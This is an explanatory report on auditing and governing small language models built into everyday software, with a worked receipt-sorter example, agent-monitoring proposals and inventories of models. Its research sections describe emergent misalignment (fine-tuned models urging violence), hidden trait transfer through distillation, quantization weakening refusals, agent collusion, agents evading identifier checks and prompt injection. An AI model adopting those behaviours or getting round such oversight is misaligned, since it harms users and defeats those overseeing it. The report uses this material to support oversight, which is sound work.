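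The maker of an operating system keeps more control over an on-device model. Google can update Gemini Nano on a customer's phone and limit how often an app calls it, without receiving the prompts.

### Three proposals for overseeing agents

Chan and colleagues write about agents that pursue goals with little supervision, such as one that books a holiday. They define *visibility* as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and examine three ways to get it.

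An *agent identifier* is a label attached to what an agent produces. When an agent sends a request to a bank, for instance, the bank could see from the label that the request comes from software and which company is responsible. The label could also link to an "agent card" that lists test results, the tools the agent may use and the model it runs on.

*Real-time monitoring* means checking an agent's activity as it happens and stopping it if necessary. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending out sensitive data. It can also combine information from many agents, since one agent's price rise might look harmless on its own but be part of collusion among several.

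*Activity logs* are stored records of inputs and outputs, which investigators can use after something goes wrong. They matter most for harms that emerge slowly. For example, bias in a hiring agent might be visible only across several years of decisions.

All these measures are easiest for the company that runs the model, because it already has access to the inputs and outputs. People who download a model and run it themselves can bypass that company, so Chan and colleagues look for other points of control in these *decentralised* deployments. Companies that rent out computing power could ask customers with very large deployments to prove that they have visibility measures. Banks and other online services could refuse requests from agents without an identifier.

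The researchers acknowledge that an agent could get around the second check by using a website the way a person does. They also acknowledge that because a few companies supply most rented computing, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. They therefore also suggest voluntary standards, supported by free software and a certification service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. They want more research before anyone puts the measures into practice.

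### What carries over to a receipt sorter

The receipt sorter has too little autonomy to count as an agent in their sense, but some of the measures would still work.

Logs carry over best. At about four bytes of text per token, a million calls a day of 550 tokens each produce 2.2 gigabytes, or roughly 800 gigabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. But logs raise privacy concerns, since receipts can reveal where employees ate and slept. A sparser log could store only the category, the model version and the model's confidence for each call. That would be enough to notice a sudden rise in receipts classified as client entertainment, but not to tell which receipts the model got wrong.

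The sorter never contacts a bank, so its identifier would have to be stored with the expense record, where an employee or an auditor could see that a particular version of a model had chosen "Meals". Adding it would take little work, because the vendor's code already handles the model's answer. Real-time monitoring could catch broken formats and unusual patterns, but it would miss a plausible wrong answer.

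The proposals for decentralised deployment work poorly for small models built into software. A company that rents out computing wouldn't notice a customer who needs one chip for 2.3 hours a day, and a model on a phone uses no rented computing. The makers of operating systems and app stores could take on a similar role by requiring every app to declare any model it contains. Microsoft requires such a declaration for its own image models.

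Most later work also focuses on agents. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urges governments to support standards for identifiers and to work with developers to understand how agents behave. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) concludes that visibility remains limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

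Canale and Soulis add a way to look for agents using evidence on employees' computers, without help from a provider or a vendor. They tested it on ordinary programs that behaved exactly like agents but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged all of these programs as agents. Canale and Soulis's detector flagged none, because it also identified the service each program contacted. An on-device receipt sorter has no such connection and doesn't run commands as an agent does, so much of this evidence would be missing.

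### The case for local models

A model that runs on the user's device is harder to notice than a remote one, but it can be much easier to check once someone knows it is there. An inspector can compute a *hash* of the weights, a short code that almost certainly changes if any bit of the file does. If the employer records the hash when it tests the expense program, it can later confirm that the weights are still the same. It can also keep a copy of the file and run a disputed receipt through it a year later. A regulator could run 10,000 test receipts through the same file without the vendor knowing.

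An employer that uses a remote model has to trust the provider to keep the old version available and to report truthfully which version produced an answer. The Gemini dispute shows that a date in a model's name guarantees little.

Local models also keep personal data away from the provider, which can matter a lot to a deployer. Slashdot's *EU Parliament Blocks AI Features Over Cyber, Privacy Fears* reports that the European Parliament turned off built-in AI features on work devices. The Parliament's support desk complained that some of them used cloud services for tasks "that could be handled locally", an objection that fully local features would have met.

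These are strong arguments, but they apply fully only when the vendor ships its own weights and doesn't change them. If the program uses a model from the operating system or browser, a system update can replace it, much as a remote provider can. The inspector would also have to freeze the prompt, the adapter and the settings. A hash identifies only an exact file, so it changes if the vendor compresses the same model differently, even if the model behaves almost identically. To find the parent of a modified model, an inspector needs tools that compare the weights themselves. Cisco has one, which TechInformed reports started with a database of about 150 base models.

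Inspectors may also lose access to the file. *TZ-LLM* (2025) cites an earlier finding that most mobile apps leave their on-device models completely unprotected. Because competitors can copy a model that cost millions to train, the paper proposes running models inside a protected part of the phone's processor. An outsider could still check whether an encrypted file had changed, but could no longer read the weights or run the model independently without the vendor's help.

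Keeping all receipts on the phone protects privacy, but it also means the vendor doesn't see its model's wrong answers unless employees report them. A program that sends receipts from older phones to a server is even harder to audit, because the hash of the on-device model would provide no information about those receipts.

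## What goes wrong when a built-in model fails unnoticed?

Apple's notification summaries are the best-documented case of a small built-in model making mistakes in public. When several notifications from one app pile up on an iPhone's lock screen, a language model condenses them into one short text. Software developer Willison (2024) understood this to be Apple's own 3-billion-parameter model, running on the phone. The feature arrived in American English with iOS 18.1 and in British English with iOS 18.2, and Heise's *False information from Apple Intelligence* notes that Apple still classed it as a beta (unfinished) version.

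### False headlines on the lock screen

An early error, in November 2024, involved the New York Times, according to T3's *Apple Intelligence feature comes under scrutiny after creating false BBC headline*. Willison says the Apple Intelligence feature shortened a headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested".

In December 2024, the week Apple's AI notification feature launched in Britain, phones showed a false notification, attributed to the BBC, that Luigi Mangione had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this about Mangione, who is accused of murdering an American health insurance executive. On 13 December the BBC announced that it had complained to Apple (The Star, *BBC complains to Apple over fake news AI notification*, 2024). Apple declined to comment (Silicon UK, *BBC Complains To Apple Over Misleading AI-Generated Headlines*).

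The errors continued. AppleInsider reports a new complaint on 3 January, after a summary stated that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship when he had only played his semi-final. Another summary stated that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. MacTrast's *BBC Once Again Criticizing Apple’s AI Feature Over ‘Fake News’ Headline Summaries* traces this error to a story about a Brazilian player. On 15 January the journalist Geoffrey Fowler posted a summary of Washington Post alerts and wrote that the summary got every fact wrong.

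Apple's plan to turn off the summaries for news apps became public the next day, 34 days after the BBC announced its first complaint. Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story* quotes Apple as saying the summaries would be "temporarily unavailable" while it worked on improvements.

Readers and journalists noticed these errors because the summaries concerned famous people and the original headlines were easy to check. The BBC couldn't monitor summaries that existed only on other people's phones, so it depended on readers to report them. Apple probably depended on complaints too, because the model ran on the device. The summaries appeared under the news organisations' names, and according to TapSmart, the only sign that AI had written them was a small arrow icon.

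Apple planned to label the summaries as a beta feature, set them in italics and let users turn them off for individual apps from the lock screen, according to Silicon Republic. Apple brought news summaries back with iOS 26 in September 2025, with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning. These changes help users recognise and distrust a summary without making the model more accurate.

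### Small errors, a million times a day

Small errors, such as misfiled receipts, can add up unnoticed. Mastercard's best fine-tuned model, described earlier, fell about 3 points short of a perfect score. If the receipt sorter gets 3% of its million daily receipts wrong, it makes 30,000 errors a day, or about 11 million a year. An employee who files 60 receipts a year would see about two of these errors and have no reason to suspect more than an occasional slip.

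An employer with 200 such employees would have 360 of its 12,000 receipts misfiled each year. Its accountants might correct some of them, but careless filing by hand would produce a similar number of errors. Only the vendor could see all 30,000 daily errors, and only if it kept records and knew the correct answers.

The damage depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. If the model confuses categories at random, many of the errors cancel out in the employer's totals, but they add up if it files most restaurant bills with wine on them under client entertainment. In Britain, for instance, a business generally can't deduct client entertainment from its taxable profits, but it can deduct meals for staff who are travelling. A consistent bias of this kind could change the tax that thousands of companies pay without making any single receipt look alarming.

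Apple's summaries show that a deployed model can keep making errors for weeks. We can't tell from them how often the model made errors, because people share screenshots of absurd summaries and ignore the accurate ones.

### Mistakes that many programs share

If ten expense programs use the same base model, an employer that switches from one to another may get the same mistakes again. An auditor's software might use that model too, and approve an expense in the wrong category because it would have assigned the same category.

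Even models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used two public collections of multiple-choice results and a set of résumé ratings.

| Data | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, 14,042 questions | 71 | 60% | 33% |
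| Hugging Face, 12,032 questions | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an underlying design or were similar in size. Accurate models also agreed more with each other, even after the researchers allowed for these factors. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. After the Cursor case, an obvious suspicion is that both derive from the same undisclosed model, but the study can't confirm this.

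A vendor that uses one model to check another can also miss these errors. When Kim and colleagues used a model as the judge, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. A vendor that uses a large model to grade its small one, especially if both are from the same family, should therefore expect the score to be too high.

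To estimate the effect on people, the researchers simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

The comparison overstates the harm from shared errors. Even accurate employers would reject some of the same applicants, because the simulation gave every employer the same job description and some applicants are a poor match for it. Earlier theoretical work cited in the study suggests that using the same algorithm can benefit applicants on average, because those who get offers have more of them to choose from. But an applicant whom every model misjudges has nowhere else to apply, and no single employer can see that this has happened.

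It is unclear whether small models share more errors than large ones. They are less accurate, and lower accuracy is associated with less agreement between models in this study. However, many small models are derived from the same few free base models, which has the opposite association.

### When fine-tuning changes more than the task

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on one narrow task can change its answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code with a security flaw. The resulting model sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity, although nothing in the training data mentioned either. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

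The original experiment found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions and 6% on a separate set of 48. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the experimenters selected the eight because they produced interesting behaviour, but chose the 48 in advance. The 6% rate is therefore the better estimate.

Training on incorrect advice can have the same effect as training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports this in GPT-4o for advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice, and a developer who reviews the training data is less likely to catch subtle errors. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some broad misalignment even after training on the most popular answers from a chemistry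 forum, though the least popular answers caused more.

The evidence on small models is mixed. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had produced the effect in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. But when Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a rate of about 2% or less in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

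Differences in training data and measurement probably explain some of this conflict. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that reported rates depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and where researchers draw the line between acceptable and misaligned. They tested eight open models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. Training on the same prompts with good answers had almost no effect, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the misalignment.

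Developers can often avoid the problem by stopping training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that most models learned the task before their other behaviour changed. In five of seven affected training runs, an earlier copy had at least 90% of the skill and no detectable misalignment. But a developer has to test for misalignment to know when to stop, and the expense company would normally test its model only on receipts.

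None of this matters much for the receipt sorter, because constrained decoding allows only six answers. It would matter more if the company fine-tuned a second model to explain travel rules to employees, because that model would write free text that employees might act on.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that don't appear in the larger model's answers. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with models of 4 and 7 billion parameters and added one with 8 billion.

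The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the results. When they asked the student to name its favourite animal, it chose the teacher's favourite more often than a control student trained on numbers from an ordinary model did. This happened for several animals, such as eagles and pandas.

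The effect was stronger for politicians. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, one student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But for elephants, dogs and tigers, the same model moved away from the teacher's preference, and the 8-billion-parameter model showed almost no effect.

Inspecting the data probably wouldn't have helped. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher model's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment could spread in the same way, so a vendor could filter every training example and still pass on a fault.

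Other experiments suggest that the effect is easily disrupted. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student to favour wolves. It named wolves 50% of the time when they tested it with the instructions used in training, but only 13% of the time without them, not far above the original 9%. The effect also varied with the rank of the adapter and disappeared under full fine-tuning. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find it under full fine-tuning, though in a model with only 0.16 billion parameters.

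Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student have to be the same model. When they were, 97% of students acquired a stronger preference than any control, with a typical rise of 35 percentage points, compared with only 18% and about 2 points when the models differed in size. A vendor that distils a large model into a small one therefore faces less risk than the original experiment suggests. The risk would be higher if the vendor used this year's receipt sorter to label the training data for next year's and built both on the same base model.

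### Compressed copies

Quantization can change individual answers without changing the overall score. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these changes *flips*. Suppose the receipt sorter is 97% accurate both before and after quantization, but makes entirely different mistakes afterwards. Then 60,000 receipts a day have switched between right and wrong. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) therefore compares results question by question.

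Compression can also weaken a model's safeguards. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. In nine versions, the quality of the text held steady or improved while the share of harmful requests the model refused fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter model whose quality score rose by 8 points. Language models did all the judging, but a second judge model from another company confirmed all nine cases.

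Compression can also make stereotypes reappear. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models on questions designed to reveal bias. After compression to 3 bits per weight, the models gave stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of the questions they had originally answered without bias.

The direction of the change is hard to predict. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. One copy complied with harmful requests less often than its original, by 10 percentage points, but it also refused more harmless ones. Another produced harmful content more often in a different test, and the third showed no significant change. A popular compression format that uses a similar number of bits left the first two models' behaviour unchanged, and Kadadekar also found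 only small changes in refusals with that format. Developers evidently can't predict a model's behaviour just from knowing that it is "4-bit", so they need to compare each compressed copy with its original.

### A receipt that contains instructions

A language model receives the developer's instructions and outside text as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. A receipt could therefore contain a sentence that changes the model's answer, which is called *prompt injection*. The receipt sorter can return only one of six labels, so the worst direct result is a wrong category. The danger is greater when a program lets the model's output run commands, search a database or contact other services.

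Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 security advisories published on GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. They labelled a random sample of 100 by hand, and 37 of these fell into more than one category. The most common were:

| Problem | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Flaws in packages, plugins and other supporting components | 44 |
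| Models with more permissions than they should have | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Exposure of confidential data | 17 |
| Uncontrolled use of computing resources | 17 |
| Use of a model's output without proper checks | 12 |

Ten of the 18 prompt injection cases also involved unchecked output, and ten involved excessive permissions. An attacker's text does more damage when the surrounding program acts on the model's output without checking it.

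The researchers found no new kinds of programming error. Most of the flaws were familiar ones, such as allowing outside text to run as code, so the usual precautions still work. A program that accepts only six labels from its model and gives it no other powers already takes two of the most useful precautions.

About a fifth of the advisories had no fix when the researchers collected them. The standard advisory form has no field for whether a language model is involved, so an employer couldn't easily search for advisories that affect its built-in models. None of the 100 advisories concerned misinformation, the category for plausible but wrong answers, so they are a poor place to look for a receipt sorter's ordinary mistakes.

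The study counts disclosed flaws in open-source packages, many of them tools for running models or building agents. It can't show how many attackers used the flaws or what harm resulted.

### How serious are these failures?

The evidence for small models in ordinary software is uneven.

| Failure | Observed in deployed software | Shown in tests or simulations | Argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady errors | Apple's false headlines | Imperfect scores on test data | Biased totals in thousands of companies' accounts |
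| Shared errors | No well-documented case | Matching wrong answers, and applicants with no interviews | People whom every program misjudges |
| Changes after fine-tuning, distillation or quantization | No well-documented case | Harmful answers, transferred preferences and fewer refusals | A routine update that makes a built-in model unsafe |
| Security faults | Disclosed flaws, with harm unknown | Prompt injection | Serious attacks through a feature nobody thinks of as AI |

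The lack of documented cases is only weakly reassuring. Apple's errors became public because they appeared under a large news organisation's name, and most built-in models have no such critic. If a fine-tuned model misfiled more receipts after an update, outsiders would probably never hear about it.

Still, most built-in tasks are low-stakes. A bad suggestion for a file name wastes a few seconds. Even a misfiled receipt is usually easy to fix, though the time adds up. If choosing a category by hand takes five seconds, the sorter saves about 1,390 hours a day across all its customers. If people spend two minutes correcting each of its 30,000 errors, they lose 1,000 of those hours. The feature still saves about 390 hours a day, but that is much less than customers might expect from the vendor's advertising.

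A fair assessment also has to compare the model's errors with those of the method it replaced. If the old list of merchants misfiled 8% of receipts, replacing it with a model that misfiles 3% prevents 50,000 errors a day. An employee who sorts a month of receipts late at night may do no better than the list. This is a good argument for built-in models, but vendors can rely on it only if they measured the old method's errors before replacing it.

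A model can do more harm than a list or a tired employee with the same error rate. If a list has the wrong entry for Trattoria Roma, a bookkeeper can correct it and know that nothing else has changed, whereas retraining a model may correct how it handles that restaurant but introduce an error for another. A model can also repeat the same mistake for every customer, while tired employees make different mistakes from one another.

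The stakes can rise without any change to the model. Suppose an employer begins to use the expense categories to decide which staff to investigate for fraud. A wrong label that once took an accountant two minutes to fix could now put an employee under suspicion, even though the model's error rate and the vendor's test results are the same.

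## How can an organisation find and list the models in its software?

To find the models in its software, an organisation can search program code, look for model files on its devices, read its network logs and ask its suppliers. The table below lists what each method could find in the expense program, depending on where the model runs.

| Method | Outside provider | Vendor's own server | Model from the operating system or browser | Weights shipped with the program |
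|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching code | The call to the provider, and often the model's name | The library that loads the model, if the search includes the server's code | The call to the shared model | The library that loads the model |
| Searching disks and app packages | Nothing | Nothing | The shared model, but not always the programs that use it | The weights, unless the vendor has disguised or encrypted them |
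| Reading network logs | The provider's address, but only if the employee's device contacts it directly | The vendor's address | At most a download | At most a download |
| Asking the supplier | The provider and the model's name | The model and its version | The fact that the program uses the shared model | The model and its version |

Searching code is the most precise method, because the code contains the instruction that calls the model. But the expense company keeps its code private, so the employer can search only open-source software and programs that its own staff wrote.

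A disk search can look for known file names, such as Chrome's weights.bin, or for signs of a common format. Files in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, begin with the letters "GGUF", so a search can recognise them even if someone has renamed them. Size is a less reliable clue. At 4 bits per weight, the smallest model that Mastercard tested would take up about 135 megabytes, less than many phone apps. A search of the installation package can miss a model that the program downloads later, as Chrome does.

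Network logs record which addresses a device contacts, so they may not show a model that an app reaches through its vendor's server. Vendors have a good reason to route requests this way, because someone could copy an access key stored in the app and run up a bill. For example, if an app sends receipts to the vendor's server, which then calls the model provider, the employer's log contains only the vendor's address, as it did before the vendor added the model.

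Asking the supplier is the only method that works for all four arrangements. The employer should ask whether any feature sends text to a language model, rather than whether the product uses AI, because a salesperson may not think of automatic form-filling as AI. It should also ask which model and version the feature uses, who runs it, and whether the supplier will give notice before changing it. The accuracy of the answers depends on the supplier's honesty and record-keeping, so the other methods are still useful as checks.

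### A large test of code search

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, studied the licences of "LLMware", their term for software that contains or calls a large language model. They first had to work out which open-source programs use which models, so they searched code on a large scale.

In February 2025, the researchers searched public GitHub projects with at least five stars. They used 363 search patterns for 23 Python libraries that can load models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A typical pattern is a line of code that imports one of these libraries.

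An import doesn't prove that a program uses a model, because programmers often leave unused imports in their code. The researchers therefore used software to find the function calls that load a model, such as `from_pretrained("bert-base-uncased")`, and to read the model's name from the brackets. If the brackets contained a variable, the software tried to trace it to a fixed name elsewhere in the code. They discarded projects where this failed and projects that only imported a library.

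This left 28,065 projects. The researchers then looked up the model names on Hugging Face and removed any that were invalid or out of date. The final dataset contained 12,180 of the projects, or 43%, which used 3,988 different models.

The other 15,885 projects seem to have had readable model names that didn't match a current model on Hugging Face. Producers may have deleted or renamed some of the models, and other names may have referred to files on a developer's own computer, but the paper gives no breakdown. The researchers had apparently already dropped the projects whose model names they couldn't read, and they don't report how many there were.

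Some of these projects could still be running a model that its producer has withdrawn. An organisation would want to know about such a model, because the producer is unlikely to publish corrections for it.

The remaining matches look reliable. Wang and colleagues checked 50 of them at random and found no mistakes, which suggests an error rate below about 6%.

The search probably missed many more programs than it mismatched. It covered only Python code that uses these libraries, so it would miss an iPhone app that calls Apple's model and, generally, a server that calls OpenAI. It would also miss the receipt sorter if the expense company's developers kept the model's name in a settings file, because the search would find the loading function but not the name, and the researchers' rules would then exclude the program.

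An organisation that searches its own code should keep these unclear cases and ask the developers about them. It also needs to separate language models from other kinds of model. Wang and colleagues' totals include image and audio models, so they do not show how many are language models.

The study also found that 5,983 (35.4%) of all the projects, models and datasets had no declared licence, including 902 models from individual developers and 339 from companies. A vendor that builds such a model into its product may have no clear right to use it.

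Wang and colleagues also reported licence conflicts in 52% of the chains that link a program to a model and sometimes to its training data. That figure probably overstates the legal risk, because their rules treat the popular MIT and Apache-2.0 licences as conflicting, although developers routinely combine software under the two. They raised 60 conflicts with the developers, who confirmed 11, rejected 9 and had not answered the other 40.

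### Software bills of materials

A search is out of date as soon as a vendor changes its software, so an organisation needs a new list from the vendor with each version. Many software companies already produce a *software bill of materials* (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, an organisation that has an SBOM for every program can quickly search them all to find the affected programs.

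In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and 17 partner organisations updated their guidance on what a software bill of materials (SBOM) should contain. The updated guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), lists 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author and date. The other eight describe each component, including its name, version, producer, licence and hash.

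When information is missing, the vendor should state whether it doesn't know the answer or is withholding it. An employer could press the vendor for withheld information, but would have to look elsewhere for what the vendor doesn't know. CISA also suggests using tools that analyse the finished program to find components missing from the SBOM.

An SBOM that follows this guidance could still leave out the receipt sorter's model, even if it lists the library that loads the model. CISA allows vendors to omit files that aren't code, and a file of weights is mostly numbers. The guidance covers AI software but adds no fields for it, and refers readers to a separate G7 document for more.

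The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which consists of the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies, worked with the European Commission on *SBOM for AI: Minimum Elements* and published it in May 2026. An SBOM for AI, often called an *AI-BOM*, also covers models and datasets. The document sorts its fields into seven groups called clusters.

| Cluster | Number of fields | What the fields describe |
|---|---|---|
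| Metadata | 10 | The list itself, and how components relate to one another |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole program, including its parts and where its data goes |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and limits |
| Datasets | 10 | The data used to train or test the models |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures and known flaws |
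| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

Despite the title, none of these "minimum elements" is compulsory, and the G7 group states that they create no new requirements.

For a built-in model, the most useful system field is probably data flow, which covers any outside services that the program calls. If the expense company sent receipts to a model provider, it would record that here. The producer field, one of the model fields, can have several entries, so Cursor could have named both itself and Moonshot AI as producers of Composer 2.

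### A record for the receipt sorter

Suppose the expense company fine-tunes a published model and runs the result on its own server. A short record based on the G7 fields might contain the following, with invented names and values.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| SBOM author | The expense company |
| SBOM timestamp | 1 October 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| System name and version | Expense program 8.4 |
| System data flow | Photograph → text recognition → receipt sorter on the company's server → category on the form |
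| Intended application area | Finance |
| Model name and version | Receipt-sorter 2026-10 |
| Model producer | Example AI (original training); the expense company (fine-tuning) |
| Model description | Sorts receipts into six categories. Fine-tuned from ExampleBase-3B, version 1.2. Less accurate on handwritten receipts |
| Model properties | 3 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each |
| Model hash value and algorithm | 7c1e…a94f (shortened), SHA-256 |
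| Model licence | Apache-2.0 |

If researchers discovered a serious flaw in version 1.2 of ExampleBase-3B, the employer could search its records for that name and find the expense program. It could then ask the vendor whether fine-tuning had removed the flaw. The vendor's engineers could use the hash to check that the server was running the model in the record. The employer couldn't, because it has no access to the server.

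The parent model is one of the most important entries, but the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group puts it under "Model description", along with the model's abilities and weaknesses. One vendor might write "ExampleBase-3B" there and another might describe the same parent as "a small model from Example AI", so a search for "ExampleBase-3B" would miss the second vendor's entry. To avoid this, a vendor can give the parent its own entry and record in the field for component relationships that the receipt sorter derives from it.

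A record for another arrangement would have more gaps. If an outside provider ran the model, the vendor would have no file to hash and would have to enter "unknown". If the program used the model on each employee's phone, the version would depend on the phone and its latest update, so no single entry would be right for everyone.

The G7 list also has no field for the prompt. If a developer added the sentence "Treat any bill with wine as client entertainment" to the prompt, thousands of receipts would change category, but the model's entries would stay the same.

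To search hundreds of these records automatically, the employer needs them in a standard format. The two widely used formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a software security non-profit. Both can now describe models and datasets as well as code. In CycloneDX, for example, the receipt sorter would have the component type `machine-learning-model`, and the vendor could name its parent model under `pedigree`. The formats make this information easier to exchange, but they don't determine which parts of it a vendor has to provide.

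### Getting vendors to keep these lists

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, that the G7 fields are not yet a workable minimum. They say that a voluntary list can't serve as a baseline and that some fields are too open-ended. For example, two vendors with identical software might fill in "security controls" in completely different ways.

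Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with a list of 21 fields, 12 for datasets and 9 for models. Separate fields record the parent model, the company that created the model and the company that supplied it. Some of the dataset fields would often be empty, because many large AI companies treat their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson would keep these fields and have vendors mark the information as unknown, partly to press the companies to disclose more.

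Under one proposal, a working group of model producers, software vendors, customers and researchers would agree on the minimum contents of an AI bill of materials (AI-BOM). Meanwhile, contracts would require suppliers to keep their own inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in their AI systems. The inventory would have to be good enough for a supplier to assess quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affected its product. The payment card industry already has a similar rule, which requires an inventory of software components but leaves the details open.

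The memo includes draft legislation for government purchasing. Officials would have 540 days to settle the minimum contents of an AI-BOM and another 180 days to change the rules so that new contracts for AI systems require one. An expense company that retrained its model every month would release 24 versions in those two years, so the contract terms used in the interim matter.

If the inventory stays with the supplier, the customer has to trust the supplier's word that it exists and is adequate. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this weakness and suggest that certification by outside firms, contract law and penalties for false claims could help. Even with this weakness, the employer would be better off than now, because it could ask whether the expense program used ExampleBase-3B and the vendor would be obliged to know.

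The proposed wording could still fail for built-in models, because it applies to "AI systems" and neither side may think of an expense program as one. An employer could avoid this by putting the clause in all its software contracts and defining the models it covers.

There is little evidence of how many vendors keep AI-BOMs today. Friedman and Leiserson describe practical implementation as "nascent" and don't estimate how many programs come with an AI-BOM. They mention several companies that sell AI-BOM services, at least two open-source projects, and more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI-BOMs internally. These examples suggest interest, but Friedman and Leiserson both favour AI-BOMs, and Friedman led work on SBOMs in the US government.

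Ordinary SBOMs are more developed. The memo cites a tracker with 88 related standards and regulations, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes an SBOM part of a product's technical documentation. But a customer may still not receive the SBOM, and it may not list the model.

### Listing uses instead of components

A *use inventory* lists the purposes for which an organisation uses AI. US federal agencies have to publish one every year under rules set by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House.

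The US government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives a 2024 total of 2,133, which makes the increase about 69%. GovExec reports an increase of 105% because it uses a 2024 count of 1,757.

Neither percentage is a good measure of how fast AI use grew. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it changed what it reported. Without NASA, the increase is about 51%. The inventory also includes uses that agencies are still planning or testing, and about 9% of its entries are for uses that have ended. It leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

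OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to count AI embedded in other systems, including common commercial software. When in doubt, agencies should include a use. For 20 common uses, such as sorting email, summarising long reports and improving the wording of a text, an agency can make one collective entry for all its offices. These uses "cannot be omitted entirely", and any use the agency considers high-impact needs its own entry.

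Sorting receipts isn't one of the 20 common uses, so an agency that bought the expense program would have to give the receipt sorter its own entry, if it knew about the model.

The US International Trade Commission, a small agency, reported only common uses of AI. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the purpose, the product and a rough number of users for each. For example, between 1 and 100 people use M365 Copilot to sort incoming email, but a reader can't tell from the entry which model does the sorting.

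A full entry might not name the model either. OMB has fields for the vendor, the system's outputs and the data used to train or test the model, but none for the model's name or version. If a vendor replaced its model or moved it to another company's servers, the entry could stay the same.

FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that the FBI tries to design its uses of AI so that they don't depend on a particular model, an approach its chief AI officer called "plug and play". She also said that the FBI had 139 approved uses, although its January inventory listed 50. The new approvals will appear in the next annual inventory.

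Agencies also make mistakes in these inventories. After an early audit of 23 agencies, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that 15 of them add missing information and make sure the data followed the guidance. Later inventories improved.

An employer needs both kinds of list. If ExampleBase-3B turns out to have a flaw, the employer can find the affected programs only from a list of components. If the employer starts using expense categories to choose which staff to investigate for fraud, the components stay the same, and only a use inventory would record the new purpose. Each entry in the use inventory could include the identifier of the program's SBOM, so that the employer could trace a flaw in a parent model to the programs that contain it and to the decisions that depend on them.

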